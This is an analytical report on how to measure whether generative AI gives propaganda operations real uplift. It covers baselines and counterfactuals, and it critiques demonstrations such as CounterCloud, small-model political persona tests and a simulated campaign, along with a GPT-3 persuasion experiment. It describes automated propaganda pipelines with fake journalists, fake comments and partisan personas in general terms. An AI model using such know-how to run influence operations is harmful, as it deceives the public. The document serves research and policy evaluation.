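# What evidence establishes that AI gives propagandists meaningful uplift

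## What uplift means and how it could be shown

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape public opinion or debate, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political groups and paid contractors run these operations, both abroad and at home. They long predate generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Before it existed, staff wrote the posts and ran the fake accounts by hand, and some operators hired outside labour. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an early survey of large general-purpose AI models, cites a disinformation campaign in which people in Russia paid American freelancers between $75 and $200 an article. A language model can now draft a passable article for pennies. Whether that campaign would have achieved more with a language model is a separate question, and much policy now depends on questions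 of this kind.

A propaganda operation can become more efficient, faster and larger without influencing its audience, yet public discussion often treats AI's uplift to propagandists as settled. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) said that generative AI was making foreign disinformation "far more effective" and harder to detect. The article quoted Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, on the efficiency, speed and scale with which operators can now "develop and deliver" material.

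OpenAI and Google DeepMind have drawn opposite conclusions about how to handle the risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the company's process for tracking severe dangers from new models, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. To stay in that process, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not say which test persuasion failed, but "measurable" and "net new" both depend on knowing what AI adds. Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the change looked like a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Five months later, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new warning level for models that could be misused to change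 beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, providers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation, reproduced in European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), includes "significantly enhancing capabilities for persuasion". "Enhancing" implies a comparison, so anyone applying the definition has to choose a baseline. Companies have made little progress on this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy the Code, lists influence operations under harmful manipulation but sets no risk tiers for that category, while it sets three each for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. The Code's signatories have discussed the more basic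 question of how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

### Production, reach and persuasion

An operation has to make content (production), get real people to see it (reach), and change what those people think or do (persuasion). Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. For example, an operation could publish ten thousand articles on a website that nobody visits, or release a fake video that millions watch and laugh at but that persuades no one.

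AI could help propagandists at any stage. In production, it drafts, translates and illustrates material. It might extend reach by giving fake accounts more convincing personalities, so that platforms take longer to remove them. It might also make propaganda more persuasive by tailoring arguments to the reader or by holding a conversation.

Policy arguments tend to treat evidence about one stage as evidence about another. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites research finding that AI-written election disinformation passed for human journalism in more than half of the cases evaluated, and that the number of AI-generated fake news sites had grown tenfold, to over 1,200 by 2024. It then presents persuasion as "a further escalation". The figures measure how much material exists and how hard it is to spot. They are only indirect evidence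 of reach, since content that escapes detection stays up longer, and they don't show how many people read any of it. DiResta (2026) separates the stages in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writing that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

### The difference AI makes

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than the same actor would achieve without it. As a subtraction:

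Uplift = result with AI plus existing tools − result with existing tools alone

Both sides of the comparison include existing tools because operators seldom rely on AI alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes threat actors combining AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Uplift can also be zero or negative, for instance if staff spend longer correcting bad drafts than they would have spent writing. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls "human uplift study" a misnomer because not all such studies find that AI improves performance.

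Organisations define uplift differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND, a US research institute, applied the term to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute limited it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI used it for the improvement of one model version over another. Anthropic's misuse reports define it as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. Two uplift figures may therefore be measured against different baselines.

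Uplift is hard to show because only one of the two results ever happens. If a propaganda office adopts a language model in March, investigators can observe its results in April with the model, but not the results it would have had without it. Statisticians call the missing result the counterfactual, and every method of showing uplift needs a substitute for it.

Random assignment is the best way to estimate how people using AI would have done without it. Suppose 100 people with some training in communications all have the same task of planning and writing a small campaign in a day. A coin toss determines whether each person can use a language model or only a search engine and translation software. Talent and effort will be roughly equal across the two groups, so the average result of the group without AI approximates what the other group would have averaged without it. The difference between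 the two averages estimates the average uplift, but not how much any one participant gained.

Researchers cannot randomly assign real propaganda offices to use AI, so they need a comparison group, which is a similar actor that did not adopt AI over the same period. In an invented example, a site publishes 100 articles a week, adopts AI, and rises to 240. A similar site without AI goes from 100 to 160 in the same months because an election is approaching. The first site gained 140 articles a week, but 60 of those would probably have come anyway, which leaves 80 for AI. This estimate assumes that the two sites would otherwise have grown alike. That assumption fails if the first site adopted AI because it had just received a larger budget. *Principles and Guidelines* likewise notes that, in organisations generally, AI use and better performance can occur together without one causing the other.

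Random assignment does not remove every problem either. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, the control group usually has basic internet access but no AI. However, search engines now have AI built in, and participants can use a chatbot at home. Either kind of access gives the control group some of the treatment, so if AI helps, the trial will tend to understate how much. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 specialists with experience of running uplift studies, add that a model may change during a study, in which case participants have not all used the same version.

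Some researchers doubt that formal statistics are suited to measuring uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded, after volunteers tried out its laboratory protocol, that hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because circumstances vary too much, and recommended detailed description instead. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that a new causal claim rest on a result that chance would produce less than once in 200 times if AI made no difference, a threshold ten times stricter than the usual convention. Close description of propagandists at work could well show where a model saves them time or lets them attempt something new. But it cannot measure the size of the difference, which is needed to support a claim that AI makes operations "far more effective".

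### Choosing the baseline

A claim of uplift can't be checked without a baseline, the result that a researcher compares with the AI-assisted one. Marginal uplift is the improvement over the best tools the actor already had. Propagandists could already hire writers, copy articles from other sites, use machine translation and buy advertising. Almost any tool looks powerful compared with having no tools at all, so the choice of baseline matters. A model that writes a fluent English article in ten seconds is a great improvement on an employee with poor English and a dictionary, but only a small one on copying a suitable article that already exists.

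The idea owes much to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which asked what additional risk openly released models create compared with older technologies, closed models or another reference point, and included disinformation among the misuses to examine. There is agreement on the principle, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers choose different reference points. In its tiers for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its misuse levels, including those for manipulation, relative to a world without generative AI. However, when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do.

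Comparing a new model with existing ones can hide a large cumulative uplift. Suppose that each of ten successive releases makes an operation 5% more effective than the previous one did. Each release looks harmless compared with its predecessor, but after ten the operation is 63% more effective than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against using existing models as the baseline for this reason, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing.

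The general claim that AI helps propagandists should therefore be tested against the tools they had before generative AI. Comparison with rival models matters when a government or company is deciding whether to allow a particular release, since blocking a model achieves little if people can download an equivalent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose files anyone can download, notes that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and other models.

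### From articles published to people moved

The three stages form a simple chain:

People moved = items published × readers per item × share of readers moved

The effect of propaganda depends on production, reach and persuasion. Because these factors multiply, a gain in one raises the overall effect by the same proportion only if the other two hold steady.

In this invented example, an operation using existing tools publishes 1,000 articles a month. Each article reaches 200 real readers, and 0.5% of them change their minds, so the operation persuades 1,000 people a month. AI then doubles its output to 2,000 articles a month.

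| Invented scenario | Articles | Readers per article | Share moved | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 1,000 | 200 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| AI doubles output, readers per article stay constant | 2,000 | 200 | 0.5% | 2,000 |
| AI doubles output, total attention is fixed | 2,000 | 100 | 0.5% | 1,000 |

If each new article draws 200 additional readers, the operation moves 2,000 people and the uplift is 1,000. But people who follow a page may not have time to read more when it posts twice as often. In that case, the same 200,000 readings are spread across twice as many articles, readers per article fall to 100, and the uplift is zero. The actual result could lie anywhere in between. With 150 readers per article, for example, the operation would move 1,500 people.

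Cheaper production can still matter when attention is fixed, because the operator can spend the savings elsewhere. Suppose the 1,000 original articles cost $100 each, within the range that the Russian campaign paid its freelancers, and AI now writes them for almost nothing. The operator spends the saved $100,000 on advertising, at an invented price of 50 cents a reader. That buys 200,000 more readings, and at the same 0.5% rate, another 1,000 people change their minds. The operator gets this extra reach on the same total budget, but only if a lack of money was limiting its reach before.

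The chain leaves out three things. It counts readings, so a person who sees ten articles is counted ten times. It uses averages, which hide the fact that online, most items usually reach few people and a few reach many. It also doesn't measure how long persuasion lasts, and someone who changes their mind may change it back within days.

The last factor is also hard to measure. By the usual statistical conventions, an experiment needs roughly 4,700 people in each group to detect a doubling in the share of people moved, from 0.5% to 1%. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, in which biology was the most common field, had a median of 110 participants. A sample that size can be enough for a trial of operators, whose output AI may change a great deal, but it is far too small to detect a change in an audience where hardly anyone is moved.

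### Four claims that call for different proof

Records can establish that propagandists used AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably originating in China, that the company banned. The operators' choice of ChatGPT suggests they found it useful, but operators also adopt tools because their managers like them or because everyone else uses them.

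One successful demonstration is enough to prove that AI has a capability. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) listed long persuasive arguments among the abilities that might emerge in future models, and current models write them readily. This does not show that propagandists previously lacked people who could write them.

To show that "AI does it more cheaply", a researcher needs the price of both the old method and the new one, for work of similar quality. The freelancers' $75 to $200 an article is a rare example of such a baseline, because covert operations do not publish what they spend. Evidence of greater speed or volume belongs here too. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study of low-quality AI content in influence campaigns, reports that production has increased in speed and scale, a finding about the first factor in the chain.

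Whichever claim about uplift they read, most readers conclude that AI changed the outcome. Showing that requires evidence that more people saw, believed or did something than would have without AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia. They wrote that laboratory work had substantiated the concern about AI propaganda in principle, but that it remained hard to determine how useful AI was to actual campaigns.

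### When uplift is meaningful

Uplift can be real but too small to matter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, and illustrates why by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. If deaths from each rose by 5%, there would be far more additional deaths from heart attacks, because they already kill so many more people. Similarly, a propaganda operation that doubles its converts from 10 to 20 gains only 10 people, while a 5% improvement in one that already moves a million people adds 50,000. Persuasion results should also be reported in absolute terms. A rise from 40% to 45% agreement is 5 percentage points, and calling it a 12.5% increase makes it sound larger.

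Uplift also depends on who uses the model. OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical weapons rank minor help to experts lowest, and help that enables novices to create a known threat one level higher. No company has published an equivalent scale for influence operations, and this ranking does not fit them well. A state already employs writers and translators, so AI may add little to its output, but the state also owns broadcasters and account networks that can distribute any extra material. A lone novice gains far more output but has no ready audience. The same model can therefore add more to the novice's output than to the state's, yet help the state persuade more additional people. A trial on students is weak evidence about either kind of operator until someone shows that the students resemble the operators in question.

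A measure of uplift also has to specify the outcome, because changing beliefs, changing behaviour and changing what people talk about are different. A reader may come to think worse of a candidate and still vote for that candidate. An operator may care more about getting a false story talked about than about converting anyone, in which case the last factor in the chain should be the share of readers who repeat the story. Google DeepMind sets a demanding standard for its manipulation level, which it labels exploratory. A model must "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as a reasonable result. Severity is hard to define in this field. The examples of severe harm in OpenAI's framework include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but a covert campaign could tip a narrow election without causing either.

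### The kinds of evidence

Researchers and companies have approached these questions in several ways. In a demonstration, someone builds an automated propaganda system and shows what it can produce. Persuasion experiments measure people's opinions after they read a message or talk with a chatbot. These experiments mostly use forced exposure, meaning the experimenter assigns participants material they might otherwise ignore. Red-team testers play the attacker to find out what a model will help with, but Paskov and colleagues note that this exercise often lacks the controlled structure needed for a reliable causal estimate. An operator trial randomly gives some people AI and others only existing tools, sets both groups the same task and compares the results. Before-and-after studies follow a real campaign across a known change, such as its adoption of a language model, without random assignment.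 In misuse reports, AI companies describe accounts they banned and what the account holders were trying to do. Investigators also track how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts, often with the six-category Breakout Scale, which rates the whole operation's spread whether or not AI contributed to it.

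## Demonstrations of automated propaganda systems

In 2023, an engineer using the pseudonym Neapaw built CounterCloud, a system in which a language model ran a propaganda website without human help. It collected articles from outlets such as RT and Sputnik, chose which to answer, wrote rebuttals under the names of invented journalists, and added fake reader comments. It also drafted replies to posts on Twitter. Neapaw set it to argue for the United States and Joe Biden, and against Russia and Donald Trump.

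Neapaw said that two people built CounterCloud in two months and that it produced about 20 articles and 50 tweets a day for less than $400 a month. Leaving aside the tweets and the developers' time, that is about 67 cents an article, compared with the $75 to $200 that the Russian campaign paid its freelancers. The comparison holds only if the articles were equally good, and the only evidence of quality was Neapaw's claim that the output was convincing 90% of the time. PGI, a firm that investigates online influence operations, noted that the developers never said how they measured "convincing". The developers also kept the website private and never sent the tweets, so CounterCloud had no audience. PGI still considered the project a warning worth taking seriously.

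### Small models in set personas

Two years later, Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, ran a more systematic test in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025). He examined whether small language models could keep up a political persona across many conversations. He defined small as at most 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), few enough to run on a high-end home computer. The four models were Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemini Nano, which comes with Google's Chrome browser.

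Olejnik wrote eight personas, each combining a political position, from far left to far right, with a style, a tone and an attitude towards other posters. Each of four models wrote as every persona in 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. In each thread, the model wrote one reply to the original post and another to the comment that had changed the poster's mind, which meant answering a strong counterargument. The models produced 11,520 replies in total and refused none of the requests.

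A copy of Qwen3, one of the four models under test, scored every reply from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the persona's style, tone and politics, and no human rated the results. Average scores were typically between 4.1 and 4.3. A separate ideology score, with a maximum of 4.6, gave most weight to political match, less to intensity and a little to typical partisan themes. For the far-left and far-right personas, Olejnik also counted a reply as extreme if it was both intense and openly partisan.

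| Model | Ideology score, replying to post | Ideology score, replying to counterargument | Extreme replies to post | Extreme replies to counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 3.47 | 3.95 | 49% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 | 3.75 | 4.05 | 64% | 85% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.45 | 3.88 | 43% | 73% |
| Qwen3 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 42% | 69% |

Olejnik concluded from these scores that the persona mattered more than the model. Differences between models explained about 5% or less of the variation in persona and ideology scores. When replying to counterarguments, the aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona produced extreme content 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, while the empathetic, analytical one did so 37% to 67% of the time. Olejnik also found that arguing with an opponent made the content more extreme, as the table shows for every model.

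The first finding covers only four small models available in mid-2025, so their similarity is little evidence of how they would compare with the largest models. The second finding depends heavily on the scoring. In one of Olejnik's published examples, a far-right persona joins a thread about whether the chicken or the egg came first. Its reply is mostly sarcasm, with a jibe about "liberal mental gymnastics", yet it received full marks for far-right politics, and the scoring model's explanation repeatedly cited its contemptuous tone. If the scoring treats rudeness as ideology, some of the hardening may just be the ruder writing one would expect in an argument.

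Olejnik repeated the scoring with the randomness turned off and got almost the same numbers, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Qwen3's scoring did not appear to favour its own replies, which received the lowest persona scores of the four. Even so, only human raters could show whether people would see the same personas. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a critical review of simulated societies, calls asking a model to evaluate its own believability the worst version of this kind of check.

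The paper opens by claiming that AI-powered influence operations "can now be executed end-to-end on commodity hardware". The experiment covered writing and scoring, but not running accounts, remembering earlier conversations or getting past a platform's defences. Olejnik also chose not to measure persuasion. The paper describes its statements about deployment as "projections about real-world use".

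### A campaign on an artificial platform

A year later, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added many of the missing parts in a simulated social network. In the main experiments, 10,000 simulated citizens shared the network with 1,000 AI operators, and an AI manager reviewed the campaign's progress and sent the operators guidance. One campaign aimed to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another aimed to lower trust in public institutions. Every citizen had a score from 0 to 10 on each attitude. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired each run with one that had the same citizens but no operators.

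All three attitudes moved as intended. Compared with the runs without operators, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 points, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.34. Results this consistent would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000.

However, the simulated citizens did not weigh the arguments and make up their own minds. When a citizen encountered a relevant post, a language model rated it, and a formula then set the change in attitude:

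Change in attitude = persuasiveness of post × trust in its source × citizen's individual weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction of post × confidence in the rating

The researchers set the update rate in advance and had not calibrated the results against real people. With the same posts and ratings, doubling that rate would double every change until a citizen reached the end of the scale, so the 0.13 points depend on the rate the researchers chose. Statistical significance doesn't remove this dependence, because it only shows that the simulator produces similar results each time it runs.

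Even if the citizens were perfectly realistic, *IO Factory* would not measure uplift, because it compares an AI campaign with no campaign rather than with one using existing tools. Its figures therefore combine whatever AI adds with the effect of having one operator for every ten citizens. Human operators might have moved the scores just as far.

Olejnik and colleagues state that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". The simulation lets them trace a change in attitude back to the post that caused it, and test how a different feed or moderation rule would alter a campaign. Olejnik's blog post about the project has a bolder title, *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, which on its own suggests a real operation, although the post soon explains that the operation took place on a simulated platform.

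### Why simulated citizens can't establish effects on real ones

Language models are poor at judging which arguments change people's minds, so replacing the formula with a model that plays each citizen and decides whether it has been persuaded may not make the simulation more realistic. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) gave eight models pairs of replies to the same post on ChangeMyView, the forum that Olejnik had used. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Judging each reply separately, the models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models also agreed with one another more than with the humans, so polling several of them would not fix the problem. *IO Factory* has the same weakness, because its formula relies on a model's rating of how persuasive each post is.

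Language models that give realistic individual answers can still misjudge a message's average effect. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared model predictions with the results of an experiment that tested climate messages on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as simple statistical regressions did, but they missed the messages' average effects by about 9 percentage points, roughly twice the regressions' error. An error that large would hide a real effect of a few points. The models were small, older ones, and newer models may do better.

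Simulated audiences are also biased towards showing effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of model simulations with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in humans. A simulated audience could therefore make an ineffective campaign look successful.

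Small design choices can also affect the results of simulations. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only the layout of a persona description, which shifted one model's cooperation in a simulated game by 76 percentage points and another's by 1 point. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that the kind of simulated listener affected which AI persuader looked best.

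Simulations are accurate enough to help choose which message to test on people next, but they don't replace that test. Hullman and colleagues report correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85 between simulated and human effect sizes in two large comparisons. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), which used ratings of political headlines, found that some models reproduced the direction of the human results while others distorted their size.

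### From "can be built" to "gives uplift"

A demonstration proves that something is feasible and sets an upper limit on its cost, since nobody needs to pay more than the demonstrators did for the same output. It also shows how few people and how little equipment the job takes. CounterCloud suggests that two engineers with a small budget could automate a propaganda site. But the cost limit applies only to the parts they built. Before the 2024 US election, the security technologist Bruce Schneier observed in *Political Disinformation and AI* that AI makes propaganda cheaper, but that running a campaign involves much more than generating content.

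These demonstrations do not establish uplift, partly because they lack a baseline and a real audience. CounterCloud's 67 cents an article is far cheaper than hiring freelancers, but no cheaper than copying articles from other sites. Olejnik's persona scores were not compared with scores for paid human commenters given the same threads. The CounterCloud articles had no public readers, and the citizens in *IO Factory* were software.

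Demonstrations do not show how much actual propagandists would gain from these systems. People who build a demonstration choose their own task and can keep adjusting the system until it works, as Neapaw did with CounterCloud's instructions. A propaganda office has existing staff, habits and targets to meet, and platforms keep deleting its accounts. It might get much less out of the same system, or much more if it has more money and an established network.

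In *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from a NATO-accredited research centre, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) describe an automated system built from commercially available tools. They then walk through a seven-day health disinformation campaign that they say achieved "measurable behavioural change". They don't explain how they measured the change or what would have happened without the campaign, and it is unclear whether the campaign ran on real platforms or is an illustration. The walkthrough therefore can't establish that the campaign changed behaviour or how much AI contributed.

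### Early warning and the question of access

The best defence of demonstrations is that they can warn platforms and governments before a real operation exists, whereas better evidence, from before-and-after studies and misuse reports, requires an operation to study. CounterCloud gave such a warning. Neapaw also rebuilt it around a model that anyone could download, which took about two more weeks and, by Neapaw's account, worked almost as well as the commercial version. In September 2025, the OECD incident entry *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) recorded that the pro-Russian network CopyCop was running its own copies of Meta's Llama 3 to supply more than 300 sites. Misuse reports from 2026 describe other automated operations.

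So the warning about feasibility was right, and it came about two years early, but it did not show how many people would read those 300 sites or believe them. A demonstration is therefore a good reason to take inexpensive precautions, such as monitoring for automated accounts and commissioning trials with a proper baseline, but a poor basis for estimating harm. Olejnik also argues that automated accounts might be detectable by their consistency, because the personas were so consistent from topic to topic. But the study did not measure human accounts, and committed partisans can be very consistent as well.

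A single good demonstration can refute a claim that something is impossible. For example, Olejnik shows that a government could not stop propagandists from automating political personas just by restricting access to large models. The replies came from small models running on ordinary hardware, where no AI company could see the requests or cut off the user. New restrictions would not remove the copies that people have already downloaded. The objections about baselines and audiences do not apply here, because the question is only whether propagandists could still automate personas.

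Olejnik's result applies to what the experiment tested, which was short English replies in a set political voice. Restrictions on model access might still slow down less skilled operators, or keep them from models that are better at long conversations. Olejnik recommends that defenders shift their effort from controlling access to detecting campaigns and disrupting the infrastructure behind them. That may be good advice, but it depends on how much each approach would reduce real operations, which the experiment did not measure.

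## GPT-3 against real Russian and Iranian propaganda articles

In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues at Georgetown and Stanford universities had thousands of Americans read either real covert propaganda or imitations of it by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Their paper, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), compares how many readers agreed with each. Unlike demonstrations such as CounterCloud, the experiment had human readers and a baseline written by propagandists themselves. The results are dated, since the survey ran almost a year before ChatGPT appeared and GPT-3 is long obsolete. The design is still worth copying, because few experiments compare AI with text from real operations.

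### How the experiment worked

Goldstein and colleagues started with six English-language articles, 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns originating in Russia or Iran. They summarized the main point of each article in a one-sentence thesis, such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians rather than terrorists. According to Washington Monthly's *AI Can Make You Believe Russian Propaganda* (2023), some of the articles made plainly false claims, such as that Saudi Arabia would pay for the US–Mexico border wall, while others took a real event, such as an American strike in Syria, and added a sinister motive.

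For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original article that contained its main point, and three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of the style and structure they wanted. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all. The researchers discarded drafts that were much shorter or longer than the originals but applied no other filter, so the 18 included articles that strayed from the main point.

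The final sample was 8,221 US adults, after the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes. Each respondent rated their agreement with a thesis statement on each of the six topics. For four topics, picked at random, they saw only the thesis statement, and these ratings served as the control. For each of the other two, they first read one article, written by either a propagandist or GPT-3. The main outcome was the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed with the thesis.

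### Persuasive, or more persuasive than before

| What respondents read | Agreed with thesis | Compared with no article | Compared with original propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | +23.0 points | – |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | +19.1 | −3.9 |
| GPT-3, the 16 articles that made the point | 45.6% | +21.2 | −1.8 |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts | 46.4% | +22.0 | −1.0 |
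| GPT-3 with edited prompts, best of three | 52.7% | +28.3 | +5.3 |

The first of the two right-hand columns compares articles produced with GPT-3 to no article. It shows that GPT-3 could write text that persuaded readers, which was worth establishing in 2021. The second column compares the GPT-3 articles to what propagandists were already publishing, and only this comparison is relevant to marginal uplift. For GPT-3 working without human help, the figure in this column is negative, so an operation that replaced its own articles with the model's would have persuaded slightly fewer of the same readers.

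Reports of the experiment often lead with the first comparison. The headline of *Study: AI propaganda is dangerously persuasive* (Hanks, 2024) fairly describes the 19-point rise, but the human-written propaganda was more persuasive by the same measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, does better by listing both effects, 21.2 points for AI and 23 for the human baseline. The 21.2 figure matches the result after a person had removed the two GPT-3 articles that missed the point. Without that step, the effect was 19.1 points.

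Goldstein and colleagues draw 95% confidence intervals in their charts without printing the numbers. Two articles per respondent make about 16,400 readings, and a rough calculation from that total gives a margin of error of about 2 points either way for the gap between GPT-3 and the originals. The 3.9-point shortfall is therefore probably real. Without the two stray articles, the gap falls to 1.8 points, which is not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that GPT-3 was then as persuasive as the original propaganda. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because with this margin GPT-3 could have been anywhere from marginally better to about 4 points worse. To show that two kinds of article are equally persuasive, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then rule out a difference of that size.

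The original articles were also a modest standard for comparison. Only 38.7% of their readers found them trustworthy and 52.4% thought them well written, and they contained typos and grammatical errors. GPT-3 did at least as well on both measures. A state with a larger budget could have hired better writers, as the Russian campaign that paid American freelancers did. The experiment therefore compares GPT-3 with what these campaigns published, not with the best writing they could have bought. OpenAI later used a harder baseline, articles by professional writers. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), that model's articles and chatbots were not more persuasive overall than the professionals' articles, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons.

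### What human editing and selection added

Propagandists do not have to publish everything a model writes, so Goldstein and colleagues tested three kinds of human help. In the simplest, a person read all 18 articles and, without regard to their scores, removed the two that never made the intended claim. This recovered about half of the shortfall, and any propaganda office could do it in minutes.

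In a second version, the researchers replaced the excerpt from the original article in GPT-3's prompt with their own clear statement of the thesis, and corrected the English in the three example articles. Agreement reached 46.4%. But respondents rated their agreement with the same sentence that was in the prompt, which gave GPT-3's articles an advantage over the originals. An article built around that sentence may score well simply because it matches the question. The researchers recognised a version of this problem and also checked the articles' credibility and style, where GPT-3 held up. Those checks are reassuring about the quality of the writing, but they don't measure how much of the agreement came from the closer match.

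The experiment also didn't test edited versions of the original articles. A fluent English speaker could have spent the same few minutes fixing their typos and stating their thesis more plainly. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of editing.

The most quoted number comes from the third version, in which the researchers edited the prompts and counted only the one article out of three on each topic that had won the most agreement from respondents. Agreement was 52.7%, more than 5 points above the originals. Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) concluded from this that AI propaganda, "with a bit of prodding", beats the human kind. It attributed the figure to the edited prompts and, incorrectly, to discarding articles that failed to make their point.

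Stafford, in a review also titled *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, dismissed this result as meaningless because dropping the lower scores must raise the average of the rest. Selection does inflate the figure. If the survey spread its readers evenly, each article had about 400, few enough for chance to affect its score. Even if three articles were equally persuasive, the highest of their scores would be about 2 points too high on average. Chance could therefore explain up to a third of the rise from 46.4% to 52.7%. But some of the remainder may be real, because articles do differ and a propagandist could pay a panel of readers to pick the strongest. A fair test would also give the human writers three attempts, choose the best article from each side with one group of readers, and measure both with a fresh group.

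### Equal persuasion at a lower price

AI-written propaganda that is about as persuasive as the human-written kind can still give propagandists uplift if it costs much less. In a policy brief on the experiment, Goldstein and colleagues argue that propagandists could put the time and money they save into fake accounts and into news websites that hide their links to a state. This is probably the most important implication of their results, but the experiment was not designed to collect the data needed to support it. The paper describes the human effort as limited and gives no hours or prices.

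How much the saving matters depends on what else the operation pays for. In the example below, the share of readers persuaded comes from the experiment, but the prices are invented: $100 for a human-written article, $5 for a GPT-3 article, and 50 cents per reader if the operation has to buy its audience.

| Invented costs, 1,000 readers | Writing | Distribution | Additional people who agree | Cost per person |
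|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer, free distribution | $100 | $0 | 230 | $0.43 |
| GPT-3, free distribution | $5 | $0 | 191 | $0.03 |
| Human writer, paid distribution | $100 | $500 | 230 | $2.61 |
| GPT-3, paid distribution | $5 | $500 | 191 | $2.64 |

Switching to GPT-3 saves more than 90% for an operation with a free audience but nothing for one that buys its readers, because the cheaper writing only offsets the slightly weaker articles. Removing the two stray articles would lower the last figure to $2.38, a saving of about 9% before paying someone to remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, which would put many operations nearer the bottom of the table.

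A price comparison alone therefore can't establish uplift through lower cost, even if it counts staff time and rejected drafts. We would also need to know how much the operation spent on distribution and have some evidence of what it did with the money it saved. Stafford doubts that the effort of writing mediocre text was ever what held propaganda back. If Stafford is right, the operation would save money, but this would change little.

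### What a survey leaves out

The experiment gave participants the articles to read, so it did not measure whether propaganda would reach readers outside the study. Goldstein told Hanks that realistic articles have limited impact if they are posted on websites nobody visits.

Respondents also gave their opinion straight after reading. Stafford suspects that many were not persuaded in any lasting sense. Someone with no view on Syrian medical supplies could read that sanctions have caused a shortage and reasonably agree when asked about it a moment later. The control condition can't rule this out, because its respondents read nothing.

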